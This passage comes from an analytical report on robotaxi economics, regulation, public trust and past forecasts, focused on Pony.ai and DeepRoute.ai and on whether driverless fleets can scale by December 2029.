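The payback time depends on what is left each day after running costs:

payback time = price of the car ÷ (daily revenue − daily running costs)

Running costs here exclude the price of the car and come to 212 yuan a day. Daily revenue of 338 yuan leaves 126 yuan, so a 230,000-yuan car pays for itself in five years. This equals the working life assumed above because a car that breaks even earns back only its price.

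Remote staff are one of the easier costs to cut. At 1,200 yuan a day for a post staffed around the clock, the daily cost per car would fall from 60 yuan to 40 if Pony.ai moved from 20 cars per assistant to the 30 it says are now possible.

| Revenue per day | Cars per assistant | Left after running costs | Payback time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 304 yuan (fares 10% lower) | 20 | 92 yuan | 6.8 years |
| 338 yuan | 20 | 126 yuan | 5.0 years |
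| 338 yuan | 30 | 146 yuan | 4.3 years |
| 394 yuan | 20 | 182 yuan | 3.5 years |
| 394 yuan | 30 | 202 yuan | 3.1 years |

Going from 20 cars per assistant to 30 saves about eight months. Further increases save less, and going from 30 to 50 would cut costs by only another 16 yuan a day. More passengers or higher fares would help more, but a price war could wipe out the savings on staff, since a 10 percent cut in fares costs 34 yuan a day.

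Empty cars are an even bigger danger. From early 2025 until that November, Pony.ai's Chinese fleet averaged 15 rides a day per vehicle. At Shenzhen's February fares, 15 rides bring in about 220 yuan, which would cover the running costs but leave almost nothing towards the price of the car. A company that adds cars faster than it gains passengers could easily fall back to that level.

### How a company can break even on every car and still lose money

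Pony.ai had broken even per car in both Guangzhou and Shenzhen before the quarters below. In Guangzhou, it did so on about 299 yuan and 23 orders a day, according to MarketBeat's *Pony AI Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). The second-quarter figures come from Tsui and Pulse 2.0's *Pony AI*, and the third-quarter figures come from the filing.

| Million US dollars | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
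| Revenue | About 36 | 44.6 |
| Robotaxi revenue (included above) | 12.1 | 17.8 |
| Gross profit | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| Operating expenses | About 72 | 76.6 |
| Operating loss | 65.7 | 68.7 |

Gross profit is revenue minus the direct costs of providing the rides, freight and equipment. It rose by $1.5 million between the two quarters, while operating expenses rose by about $4.5 million. Most of these expenses are for research and development, which came to $60.1 million in the third quarter. Spread over Pony.ai's robotaxis, that is about 1,600 yuan per car per day, nearly five times what a car in Shenzhen took in. Some of the research is for trucks, but the expense is still very large for a fleet of under 3,000.

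潮涌AI's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) points out that per-car accounts also leave out the cost of starting in new cities and expanding abroad. Pony.ai's list of per-car costs doesn't include mapping a new city or training the driving model either.

A larger fleet can spread these costs, but only if each car earns more than it costs. Pony.ai's third-quarter operating loss was about 5 million yuan a day. If each additional car made a profit of 50 yuan a day after depreciation, the company would need about 100,000 more cars to cover the loss, even if its overheads stayed the same. At 76 yuan a day, the best case in the payback table, it would need about 66,000. So Pony.ai could hardly become profitable on Chinese fares alone before the fleet reading of Liu's forecast came true.

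Pony.ai's net profit or loss is a poor guide to how its robotaxi business is performing. Its net loss more than doubled from a year earlier to $136.3 million in the third quarter, mainly because securities it owned fell in value by $77.0 million, according to 凤凰网财经's *昔日明星科技股，跌掉四分之三* (2026). In the last quarter of 2025, a rise in the value of such securities had given it its first net profit, although its operations lost $73.9 million.

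Pony.ai's robotaxi revenue includes both fares and sales of cars to partners, who help run them while Pony.ai supplies the technology. The filing doesn't separate the two, but it divides the company's total revenue into services and products. If all the truck revenue came from services and all the "intelligent solutions" revenue came from products, robotaxi services brought in about $7 million and cars delivered to partners about $10.5 million. At 338 yuan per car per day, about 1,500 cars would earn $7 million in a quarter, and the average fleet was more than one and a half times that size.

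TMTPost argues that this arrangement lets Pony.ai expand without paying for every car, and could bring in licence fees for as long as the cars run. But whoever buys a car still has to earn back its price. If the car only breaks even, nothing is left for the partner's profit or Pony.ai's fee. DeepRoute.ai would face the same problem if it supplied software to fleets that its carmaker customers owned.

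Pony.ai had $1.15 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of September and used $78.2 million on operations and investment in the third quarter. At that rate, the money would last until the middle of 2030, after Liu's deadline. Losses alone therefore needn't stop fleets from growing before the deadline, as long as companies don't have to buy most of the cars themselves.

### Why Chinese companies go abroad

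Robotaxis in China have to compete with cheap human drivers. Pony.ai's Shanghai fares are close to those of ordinary taxis, and riders surveyed by Wang and colleagues rated robotaxi prices better than those of human-driven ride-hailing. These prices help fill the cars, but the competition leaves little room to raise them.

In the United States, passengers have paid more to ride without a driver. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected quotes in San Francisco in the spring of 2025 and found that Waymo averaged $20.43, Uber $15.58 and Lyft $14.44. Tesla has charged less. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate of $1.50 to $2 a mile for Cybercab trips of 3 to 8 miles, so a five-mile ride would cost $7.50 to $10. A car that gave 25 such rides a day would take in about $190 to $250, compared with $59 for Pony.ai's cars on their record day in Shenzhen.

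Gulf fares are also higher than Chinese ones. The minimum taxi fare in Dubai is about 12 dirhams, or 22 yuan, which is more than Pony.ai's average revenue per ride in Shenzhen on its best day. Gasgoo reports that WeRide has broken even per vehicle in Abu Dhabi. WeRide's higher-margin foreign business provided 45.7 percent of its third-quarter revenue, according to 红星资本局's *Robotaxi双子星三季报* (2026), but the company as a whole still lost money.

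James Peng of Pony.ai told Tsui that he looks for cities with relatively expensive taxis and favourable rules. Higher fares could let the company cover its losses with far fewer cars. If each car abroad made a profit of $50 a day after all its own costs, Pony.ai would need about 15,000 of them to cover its present operating loss, compared with 100,000 cars making 50 yuan a day each. But wages, repairs and insurance will also cost more there, and local partners such as Uber will want a share.

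For the Chinese market to become as large as Wang and colleagues expect, each car would have to earn much more. They put the potential market in 2035 at $117 billion from 3.7 million robotaxis, or about 610 yuan per car per day. That is 80 percent more than Pony.ai's February average in Shenzhen. Larger operating areas make longer trips possible, which could provide some of the increase. But if robotaxis replace a large share of human drivers, competition between operators could push fares down.

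### Waymo and Apollo Go

Each Waymo car gives about as many rides a day as a Pony.ai car but brings in far more money. Waymo's California ride count and the estimated size of its fleet there imply 23 or 24 rides per car per day in September. At $20 a ride, each car would bring in about $470 a day. If Waymo's whole service averaged the same fare, 630,000 rides a week would bring in around $650 million a year.

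Waymo's costs are also much higher. Its parent, Alphabet, reported an operating loss of $4.4 billion in 2024 for "Other Bets", the group of businesses that includes Waymo. That figure is old and covers other ventures, so it doesn't measure Waymo's current losses. But fares of $650 million would cover Waymo's costs only if it were spending far less than the whole group did in 2024.

Driving without passengers raises the cost of each paid mile. Tesla's long-term goal for the Cybercab is 20 cents a mile for electricity, depreciation, insurance and repairs. If 47.9 percent of its miles were empty, as Waymo's were in California in the third quarter, the cost would be 38 cents for each mile with a passenger. That would still be low compared with current fares, but it doesn't include the cost of remote assistants.

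Baidu's Apollo Go has one of the cheapest vehicles and, according to Gasgoo, makes a profit in several core Chinese cities. Gasgoo doesn't give the revenue per car or the costs that Baidu counted, so this is weaker evidence than Pony.ai's Shenzhen figures. The Wuhan breakdown also shows that a safety failure can make even a low-cost service lose money. Baidu's cars there earned no fares for about four months. In that time, a 200,000-yuan car with a five-year life loses about 13,000 yuan of its value, whether or not it carries anyone.

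### Do parcels pay better than passengers?

Neolix argues that carrying goods is a better business than carrying passengers because its delivery vans can work through the night, when about half of its orders in Qingdao arrive. Robotaxis can also run all night, as Pony.ai's do, but most of their potential passengers are asleep then.

Night work shortens the payback time. A vehicle that earns the same amount every hour pays for itself twice as fast if it works 20 hours a day instead of 10. But it also wears out sooner. Pony.ai's light truck has a design life of 20,000 operating hours, which would last five and a half years at 10 hours a day and less than three at 20. The owner gets the money back earlier and saves on costs that depend on time, such as parking and interest, but the total earned over the vehicle's life rises much less than daily earnings do.

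Vans also have advantages unrelated to the time of day. Neolix already manages with about one worker for every 50 vans, and its chief executive, Yu Enyuan, told 定焦One that 100 or more would be close to ideal. At the wages assumed for Shenzhen, one worker per 50 vans would cost 24 yuan a day per van, compared with 60 yuan per robotaxi when one assistant covers 20. Freight customers may also save more than passengers. Pony.ai expects its driverless light truck to move goods for 40 to 50 percent less per kilometre than a human-driven one, according to *Pony.ai Drives Commercialization at Scale with Lower-Cost Robotaxis*.

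Pony.ai's accounts, however, don't support a general rule that carrying goods is more profitable than carrying passengers. The company said its robotaxi services earned relatively high margins in 2025, and it attributed a fall in its gross margin late that year mainly to trucks' growing share of revenue. Those trucks mostly do heavier and longer-distance work than Neolix's vans, so Pony.ai's results don't refute Neolix's case for parcels. But they suggest that profit depends more on the route and customer than on whether the vehicle carries people or goods.

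## Will governments and the public allow it?

Robotaxis need permits to carry paying passengers, and governments can refuse or suspend those permits however good the software is. China stopped issuing new permits for nearly three months in 2026, after Baidu's cars broke down in Wuhan. It has since started again, and Shenzhen and Shanghai plan to admit more driverless vehicles. Governments will probably let robotaxi fleets keep growing until the end of 2029, with interruptions, but they probably won't allow private cars to drive without a human responsible for the driving by then.

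### How a Chinese company gets the operator out of the car

In China, national ministries set safety standards and decide which models carmakers may sell. Cities decide which roads to open, how many cars a company may run on them, and when the safety operator may leave the car.

China Daily's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025) quotes Ge Lei, a manager at the Shanghai taxi company Dazhong, on the usual order of steps:

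1. The company tests its cars on public roads without passengers.
2. Passengers take trial rides.
3. The company charges for rides in a pilot service.

A company has to qualify first with a safety operator aboard and then again without one. Dazhong and Baidu got a permit for rides with safety operators in Shanghai's Jiading district in April 2023. They started a driverless pilot in the Jinqiao area of Pudong 28 months later. The pilot had five cars, ran on weekdays from 9 am to 6 pm, and picked passengers up only at about 70 fixed stops.

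Shanghai issues separate licences for road testing, for taxi services with an operator aboard and for fully commercial services. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government, the city licensed 932 vehicles from 41 companies in 2025. Only 192 of them, from 13 companies, could carry passengers in demonstration services. A company's fleet can therefore be much larger than the number of cars it may use as taxis.

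Pony.ai's history gives an idea of how long the whole process takes. The dates come from China Daily.

| City | Pony.ai's first rides | Later approval | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guangzhou | December 2018 | Driverless commercial trial in Nansha district, December 2023 | 5 years |
| Beijing | May 2020 | Driverless rides, August 2023 | 3 years 3 months |
| Shanghai | July 2021 | First demonstration permits, July 2025 | 4 years |
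| Shenzhen | May 2022 | Commercial pilot in Bao'an district, January 2024 | 1 year 8 months |

Newcomers should be faster, because Pony.ai spent part of this time waiting for cities to write the rules. XPeng got a permit for demonstration services only eleven months after announcing its robotaxi business. But a company has to apply for a new permit in each city.

National guidelines could also affect costs. In 2023 the transport ministry asked for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Pony.ai had one remote assistant for about 20 cars in Guangzhou at the end of 2025, so either cities don't enforce the ministry's ratio or they don't count these assistants as safety officers. If cities enforced the ratio, a post that costs 1,200 yuan a day would add 400 yuan to each car's daily cost, more than a Pony.ai car in Shenzhen took in on an average day in February.

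### Which permits does DeepRoute.ai hold?

DeepRoute.ai hasn't made clear what governments allow its robotaxis to do. Ang reports that they run in three cities, including Shanghai, but names no licence for any of them. If the company charges for rides in Shanghai, the city requires it to hold a licence to carry passengers and have a taxi company as its partner. Even with that licence, it could still need an operator in every car.

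The service began in 2026, and China issued no new Level 4 licences between April and July, so DeepRoute.ai probably got its permits either early in the year or in the past few months. It may already be testing in Shenzhen, where Liu expects to open to the public "very soon". Until the company publishes its permits, outsiders can't tell whether it has reached the first or the last of Ge's steps without an operator.

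### The pause of 2026

*China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, describes the government's response to the Wuhan breakdown. In April, three national agencies called in officials from cities with robotaxis or pilot projects. The agencies told local governments to review their own operations and improve safety monitoring. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or enter new cities, though Pony.ai and WeRide said their existing services were running normally.

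The review ended in late June, and cities slowly began to issue permits again. Momenta, DeepRoute.ai's larger rival, got one of the first, for Shenzhen. Tessier (2026) notes in *Robotaxis en Chine* that the permit covers only testing, not a commercial service without a safety operator, and that each city still has to make its own safety assessment.

On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish the findings about the breakdown, according to FintecDaily. By late July neither the government nor Baidu had published them. Unless officials have privately explained the cause, a company such as DeepRoute.ai can't check whether its own cars have the same weakness.

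China had halted permits because of Baidu at least once before. The earlier freeze, which began in late 2024, followed protests by Wuhan residents who feared for taxi drivers' jobs. Two pauses in two years suggest that another is more likely than not before December 2029, and a competitor's mistake could delay DeepRoute.ai by months.

Such pauses have not stopped fleets from growing. Pony.ai's fleet grew by about 70 percent in the first half of 2026, although the freeze covered much of the second quarter. Some of the new cars may already have had licences, and others may have been abroad or waiting for permission. A forecast based on fleet growth in 2026 already includes the effect of one pause, so it shouldn't subtract for another of the same length. A crash that killed several passengers could cause a much longer pause.

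### National standards and the first Level 3 cars

On 30 July 2026 China approved its first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721—2026, which is due to take effect on 1 July 2027. A system must be at least as safe as a qualified and attentive human driver, according to the industry ministry's announcement, carried by Legal Daily (2026).

This is a stricter test than beating the average driver, and crash records alone can't show whether a system passes it. The standard instead relies on inspections of the company's safety procedures, a file of safety evidence for each product, and confirmation tests by an outside laboratory on a track, on roads and in simulation. The laboratory can check whether a car stops for a dummy pedestrian, but it can't drive far enough to distinguish a car that crashes every 500,000 km from one that crashes every five million km.

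The standard also addresses the weakness exposed in Wuhan. According to Phoenix Tech, the draft officials completed in June required a car's own computers to handle a lost connection or a failure of remote assistance. A car that merely stops in a traffic lane might pass, depending on what the laboratory accepts as a reasonable response.

DeepRoute.ai says it can retrain its model in 12 hours, but it can't send the new version to customers that quickly. Since February 2025, the industry ministry has required carmakers to file software updates with it before releasing them over the air. The rule delays fixes, but it also makes a bad update less likely to reach 600,000 cars in one night.

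The Level 3 approvals of December 2025 show how careful the ministry is with cars that people might one day buy. It let the Deepal SL03 drive itself at up to 50 km/h in traffic jams and the Arcfox Alpha S at up to 80 km/h, each on specified expressways. Fleet companies connected with the carmakers ran the trials, so the approvals did not let private owners use Level 3 driving. They came about two years after the ministries announced the programme in November 2023, and both models still need a person ready to take over.

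### What Shenzhen and Shanghai have announced

City governments are more eager. In June 2026 Shenzhen said it would let companies test and demonstrate fully driverless vehicles on public roads, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem* (2026). The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026) reports that Shenzhen has also amended its rules to make it easier for companies to enter the market and to explore opening the whole city to robotaxis. The city now sorts its roads into tiers, so a newcomer could begin on the easier ones, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026).

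Shanghai followed in August with plans for a "leading zone" for advanced automated driving. The city wants to use the technology at scale in heavy trucks, buses, taxis and logistics, and to connect transport hubs with industrial parks.

These announcements help DeepRoute.ai, whose home city is Shenzhen. But a plan to explore opening a whole city doesn't authorize any company to operate there, and neither city has published a number of robotaxis for its plan. Beijing's demonstration zone, one of the most established, has tested more than 1,500 vehicles, including delivery vans, minibuses, street sweepers and patrol vehicles. If the forecast is about fleet size, meeting it would take about 2,000 robotaxis in each of fifty cities.

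### Who pays after a crash?

Shenzhen's regulation on connected vehicles, in force since August 2022, was the first in China to settle who is liable when a car with no driver crashes. If the car is at fault, its owner or manager compensates the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer or seller if the car was defective. When someone is in the driver's seat, that person is liable first, even if the system was driving.

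The rule helps victims, who don't have to prove which line of software failed. The companies are left with the harder job of agreeing on who was at fault. A Shenzhen robotaxi could belong to a taxi firm, be built by Great Wall Motor and run on DeepRoute.ai's software, and all three companies might disagree about what caused a crash. Their contracts and insurance will have to settle who bears the loss. A private owner would have more reason to worry, because they would be the first to pay if the car crashed while driving itself.

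Britain protects the owner better. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim of a self-driving car and can then claim against the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, and makes an authorised company responsible instead.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so the developer of a defective driving system can be directly liable alongside the carmaker. If DeepRoute.ai turns its joint work with TomTom in Paris into a product, it won't be able to leave all the liability to its customers.

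### The four places on Liu's list

Liu said the company is discussing expansion into Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Kazakhstan. The UAE is the most promising because WeRide already carries passengers there with nobody at the wheel.

Dubai has had a law on automated vehicles since 2023. Its transport authority licenses operators, and the operator compensates victims before seeking the money from whoever was at fault. The emirate wants a quarter of all trips to be driverless by 2030. Trips on its driverless metro count toward that target, so robotaxis need to supply only part of it. Permits are easier to get because officials need companies to help meet the target. DeepRoute.ai will find it harder to compete, since Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai arrived years earlier.

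Saudi Arabia's transport regulator opened a trial service in Riyadh in July 2025, using WeRide's cars with safety operators aboard. The country is now one of nine that have licensed WeRide's vehicles, according to 新浪汽车's *文远知行获西班牙首张L4级自动驾驶乘用车运营牌照* (2026). DeepRoute.ai could follow the same route with a local partner, but most of the work of deploying driverless cars at scale would remain after it got a licence to start testing.

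Hong Kong has allowed trials under a special licensing system since March 2024. The first licence went to Baidu and covered ten cars in North Lantau, near the airport, with a backup operator aboard. The licence runs until 8 December 2029, so the government evidently expected a long trial. That date is almost exactly the end of Liu's three years. Cars drive on the left in Hong Kong, unlike in mainland China, so DeepRoute.ai would need new evidence that its software is safe there.

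Kazakhstan has the weakest precedent of the four places. It is not among the nine countries that have licensed WeRide, and DeepRoute.ai might have to help officials write a procedure before it could apply. Approval under a new procedure can be quick if the government wants the service. But DeepRoute.ai has said only that it is discussing expansion, so none of the four should count as a future market yet.

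### The United States

American states decide whether driverless cars may use their roads. California requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial use. Another regulator must approve paid rides. Texas was far more permissive until 2026, when it began requiring state authorisation for commercial driverless services.

California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving was narrower than China's pause. It applied to one company and one kind of road, so Waymo's city services continued, as did its competitors' services. The ban also forbade driverless tests on freeways, and California will lift it only when Waymo has shown that its fixes work, according to 凤凰网's *加州禁令引发连锁反应，Waymo暂停全美Robotaxi高速公路服务* (2026). Waymo can still test there with trained specialists in the driver's seat. A regulator that can restrict one function has less reason to stop a whole industry,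 so a company's growth in the United States is less vulnerable to a rival's failure.

Federal vehicle standards are a separate obstacle for cars without steering wheels. A company can either certify that such a car meets the existing standards or ask for an exemption. Tesla certified the Cybercab before the federal regulator opened its inquiry into the car. The law has long limited exemptions to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any twelve months, far too few for a large fleet. In August 2025, Zoox received a different exemption that covered demonstrations but didn't allow it to charge for rides. Waymo avoids the problem because its cars still have steering wheels.

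The American market is effectively closed to DeepRoute.ai. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule that bars passenger cars with Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks, starting with model year 2027. A ban on connectivity hardware from those countries starts with model year 2030. The ban on driving software covers Levels 3 to 5, which include the driverless systems Liu was talking about. The department justified it on the grounds that a foreign government could use such systems to collect data or take control of cars.

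The rule also matters for Waymo, the world's largest robotaxi operator, because its Ojai van is built on a Chinese vehicle from Geely's Zeekr brand. Waymo installs its own driving system in the United States and says the vans arrive without Chinese connectivity. If the US government extended its restrictions to the vehicle itself, Waymo would have to find another supplier.

### Europe and the United Nations rules

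Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and the government plans to bring it fully into force in the second half of 2027. A car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human, which is much the same standard as China's. The government also created a permit for small pilot passenger services without an operator from spring 2026. Britain has so far welcomed Chinese companies. Apollo Go began testing in the London borough of Brent on 28 July, with operators aboard, and hopes to carry the public in 2027, according to People's Daily Online's *Chinese autonomous taxi technology enters European markets* (2026).

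The EU has had approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. They limited a manufacturer to 1,500 cars of each type a year, and the European Commission has said it wants to raise that limit. EU approval covers only the vehicle, and each country decides where a service may operate.

European countries are moving at different speeds. Passengers in Zagreb have been able to book a service that uses Pony.ai's technology since April 2026, with trained operators aboard in the early phase. Momenta got a nationwide German test permit in July. In September, Spain issued its first Level 4 licence for passenger cars to WeRide and its partners. It covers a few dozen vehicles in Madrid, each of which must carry an operator. In June, 18 EU states signed a declaration of intent on shared test areas and coordinated permits. If they follow through, companies could avoid repeating the whole process in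 every country.

Europe has no general ban on Chinese driving software like the American one. However, a vice president of Pony.ai told Global Times that European data rules make entry costly because robotaxis constantly film people and number plates. An American-style ban would be the larger danger, since it could shut DeepRoute.ai out of Europe at short notice.

In June 2026 the United Nations approved a global regulation on automated driving systems, which China led the work on. The ministry says its own standard agrees with the regulation's core requirements but is more detailed. The regulation gives countries a common text to adopt, but doesn't itself allow any car onto the road. Governments that supported it must start their own adoption procedures. A company may then be able to reuse much of its safety evidence abroad, though it will still need local permits.

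### Do people trust driverless cars?

Most American drivers don't trust self-driving vehicles. In early 2025 the American Automobile Association, a motorists' group, found that 13 percent of drivers would trust one to carry them, up from 9 percent a year before, while 61 percent said they were afraid. In November 2021 Pew Research Center asked 10,260 American adults whether they would want to ride in a driverless passenger vehicle, and 37 percent said they would. The two results don't show a fall in trust, because someone can want to try a ride without trusting the car.

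Chinese consumers have been more relaxed about autonomous vehicles than Americans. In the consultancy Deloitte's 2020 survey of more than 35,000 people in 20 countries, 35 percent of Chinese respondents agreed that autonomous vehicles "will not be safe", compared with 48 percent of Americans. The Chinese figure was up from 25 percent a year earlier, so a large lead in trust can shrink quickly. The survey also predates the Wuhan breakdown and was done when robotaxis were rare.

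People with direct experience of driverless cars tend to be more positive about them, but the reason is unclear. After Uber tested automated cars in Pittsburgh, the cycling group BikePGH surveyed local people in 2017. Penmetsa and colleagues found that those who had shared the road with the cars expected greater safety benefits from them. Few of these people had ridden in one, though, and the cars had human operators. Surveys of riders would also be skewed, because people who distrust driverless cars rarely book them. A better study would question the same people before and after their first ride, including some who had to be persuaded to take it.

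Riders' accounts suggest that nervousness can pass quickly. Tang Yuyang, a 16-year-old who took one of Pony.ai's first commercial driverless rides in Shanghai, told China Daily that he was a little nervous but mostly excited, and found the trip smooth. But he is an enthusiast who booked on the first morning, so he isn't a typical passenger.

A large fleet can find enough customers even when trust is low. At 25 rides per car per day, 100,000 robotaxis would need 2.5 million rides a day worldwide. If only 13 percent of America's roughly 240 million licensed drivers were willing to ride, that would be more than 30 million people in the US alone. Distrust is more dangerous politically, because people who would never book robotaxis can still vote for politicians who promise to ban them.

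### What happens to taxi drivers?

Fears that taxi drivers would lose their jobs have already delayed robotaxis in China. In 2024 people in Wuhan protested against Baidu's growing fleet for this reason. Late that year, regulators stopped issuing permits to calm the public, and they did not resume until early 2025. The cars had not broken down this time, so safer software would not have prevented the freeze.

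A rough calculation shows why drivers are worried. If robotaxis made a tenth of taxi and ride-hailing trips in China's large cities, they would provide about 3 million rides a day, the work of 150,000 drivers making 20 trips each. The industry says it will create new jobs, such as remote monitoring. But those rides would take 120,000 robotaxis, which would need about 12,000 remote staff a day over three shifts if each assistant monitored 30 cars. Cleaning, charging and repairs would add more jobs, though human-driven taxis need those services too.

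China had issued about 7.5 million ride-hailing driver licences by late 2024, so 150,000 jobs would be a small share nationally. But many licence holders drive only part-time, and the losses would be concentrated in the cities with the most robotaxis. Drivers who kept their jobs could also earn less because of cheaper competition.

Shanghai requires robotaxi companies to work with traditional taxi firms, which clean, charge and maintain the cars, deal with incidents, and get a share of the new business. Ge, whose company benefits from the rule, says it helps the old operators change with less risk. The rule protects taxi companies better than drivers, because a company like Dazhong can earn money from cars that don't need its drivers. Officials in Wuhan have discussed how drivers could move into other work, 虎嗅网 reports.

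In the United States, the Teamsters union has campaigned for state and local laws that would require a human in the vehicle, and in 2025 some Boston city councillors proposed such a rule. This would still allow robotaxis but remove their main economic advantage. State and city politicians can often act on drivers' complaints more easily than Beijing can, but they can block robotaxis only in their own state or city.

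### Which approvals could come by December 2029?

The estimates below concern permission alone. A company might get a permit and still lack the cars, customers or money to use it.

| Step | Position in late 2026 | By December 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepRoute.ai gets driverless permits in a few Chinese cities | No published permit | Likely |
| A large Chinese city opens most of its area to robotaxis | Shenzhen is exploring it | Likely |
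| Dozens of Chinese cities each admit about 2,000 robotaxis | Beijing's zone has tested 1,500 vehicles of all kinds | Possible |
| DeepRoute.ai runs driverless cars in the Gulf | In discussion | Possible |
| Britain's full licensing system begins | Planned for late 2027 | Likely |
| The United States admits DeepRoute.ai's driverless software | Barred from model year 2027 | Very unlikely |
| China lets carmakers sell driverless private cars in volume | Level 3 trials, with fleet cars | Unlikely |

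The third row matters most for the number of robotaxis. Chinese cities compete for new industries, and Neolix has already won permits for delivery vans in more than 300 cities and regions, so local governments can approve driverless vehicles widely. But robotaxis are more contentious than delivery vans, because passengers complain when one breaks down and 2,000 of them in a city take work from thousands of drivers. Cities would have to raise their limits in 2027 and 2028 to give factories and operators time to respond.

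Private cars face a longer approval process. Even if the industry ministry opened a trial programme for them in early 2027, and that programme took as long as the Level 3 one, the first approvals would come in early 2029. If those approvals, like the Level 3 ones, covered only fleet cars at low speeds, private buyers would still be waiting at the end of Liu's three-year forecast.

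## How have earlier forecasts fared, and what do other forecasters expect?

Since the mid-2010s, companies have been promising driverless cars within a few years, and most of the best-known dates passed without them. Forecasts have been more accurate since the first services opened, though companies still often deliver only about half the cars or cities they promise. Most outside forecasters expect robotaxis at scale in 2030 or later, so Liu's date is earlier than most but close to some.

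### Promises since 2015

In March 2015 Google hoped to have its self-driving cars on the roads within a decade, according to The Register's *Bad news* (2015). Carmakers soon announced much earlier dates. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks responded with more cautious predictions, which he has scored every year since. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) gives the results after eight years.

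Two of the newer promises in the table come from press reports. Austin (2025), in *People, not new technologies, are the next hurdle in robotaxi adoption*, reported Elon Musk's claim about half the US population, and zhangxinyue (2025), in *Autonomous Driving Pioneer Says Autonomous Driving Nears Commercial Inflection*, described Waymo's plan for 15 cities. The other companies announced their targets themselves.

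| Forecaster and date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Google, March 2015 | Self-driving cars on the roads within about ten years | Came true: public driverless rides in Phoenix from October 2020 |
| Ford, August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a high-volume ride service in 2021 | Missed: Ford's self-driving venture, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Missed: people still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
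| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis at scale in big cities in 2019 | Missed: paid driverless rides began in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| Brooks, January 2018 | No driverless taxi with free choice of stops in a major US city before 2032 | Too cautious by about eight years |
| Waymo, March 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars in the first two years of production | Missed: 1,500 in May 2025 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Missed: first paid rides in June 2025 |
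| Baidu, November 2021 | Service in 65 cities by 2025 | Missed: 22 cities in autumn 2025 |
| Pony.ai, 2025 | 1,000 robotaxis by the end of 2025 | Kept: about 1,160 |
| Tesla, July 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by 2026 | Missed: Austin and Dallas in late 2026 |
| Waymo, 2025 | 15 US cities by 2026 | Kept: 15 metropolitan areas in November 2026 |

Ford, Lyft, General Motors and Tesla made their early promises before any company had opened a driverless service to the public. They had seen prototypes drive well, but nobody knew how long it would take to fix the remaining faults. Pony.ai and Waymo made their 2025 promises when their driverless cars were already carrying passengers, and they had to forecast only a year or so ahead.

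Waymo's Jaguar plan is the most useful failure for judging Liu's forecast. The technology worked, and Waymo was carrying members of the public around Phoenix in driverless cars less than three years after announcing the plan. But seven years after the announcement, it had less than a tenth of the 20,000 cars planned. Liu could also be right that the technology is "mature enough" but years too early in predicting driverless cars at scale.

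Experience doesn't make every forecaster accurate. Tesla was already giving paid rides in Austin when Musk made the claim about half the population. Only about 3 percent of Americans live in the Austin and Dallas metropolitan areas, so Tesla would have fallen far short even if it had served every street in both.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

Brooks also keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that senior executives had made by 2017. Eighteen had come due by the start of 2026, and by his count none had come true, even late. An executive's confidence was therefore a poor guide at the time to whether a forecast would come true.

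The score depends on Brooks's strict definition of driverless, which excludes Waymo's cars because remote staff sometimes tell them what to do. The definition used here allows remote assistance, so a few of the 18 might count as late instead of unfulfilled.

Brooks's own predictions have held up better, but some were too pessimistic. In January 2025 he conceded that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like" the one he hadn't expected before 2032, although he added that it still had humans in the loop. In January 2026 he thought Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a robotaxi without a steering wheel. Eight months later Tesla began paid rides in one, the Cybercab, though only in part of Austin.

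Brooks's prediction that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 looks safer. He marked it correct 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, after relaxing his definition to include Waymo's cars, because he expected Waymo to be in ten cities at the end of 2026 and didn't think it could multiply that by five in a year. Waymo has since reached 15 metropolitan areas, but it would still have to more than triple that number during 2027.

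Journalists have also been too quick to side with the sceptics. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* described the sceptics as "ultimately validated" because the authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets. The order applied to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. Waymo kept operating, and its fleet has grown more than sixfold since mid-2024.

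Any list like the one above will contain too many failures. Ford's promise made headlines, and so did its failure, but few people outside the industry noticed when Pony.ai passed 1,000 cars on time. People also forget how bold a successful forecast once sounded, and hardly anyone now remembers this about Google's ten-year forecast. Companies bias the record in the other direction, because they tend to repeat the targets they have met and quietly drop the rest. The table is therefore better evidence of how forecasts go wrong than of how often they do, and a success rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

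### DeepRoute.ai's own targets

DeepRoute.ai's record is short, and it is better for driver assistance than for robotaxis.

| Date | Target or claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | High-definition maps are "indispensable" for large-scale deployment | Abandoned |
| December 2022 | Bring the system to market with a carmaker before 2025 | Kept in 2024, as driver assistance |
| October 2025 | More than 200,000 equipped cars by the end of the year | Met, or very nearly |
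| October 2025 | Robotaxi service by the end of the year | Late: began in 2026 |
| April 2026 | One million equipped cars during 2026 | Over 600,000 by 2 December |
| April 2026 | More than 1,000 km between critical interventions in 2026 | No result published |
| April 2026 | Daily use rate above 50 percent in 2026 | No result published |

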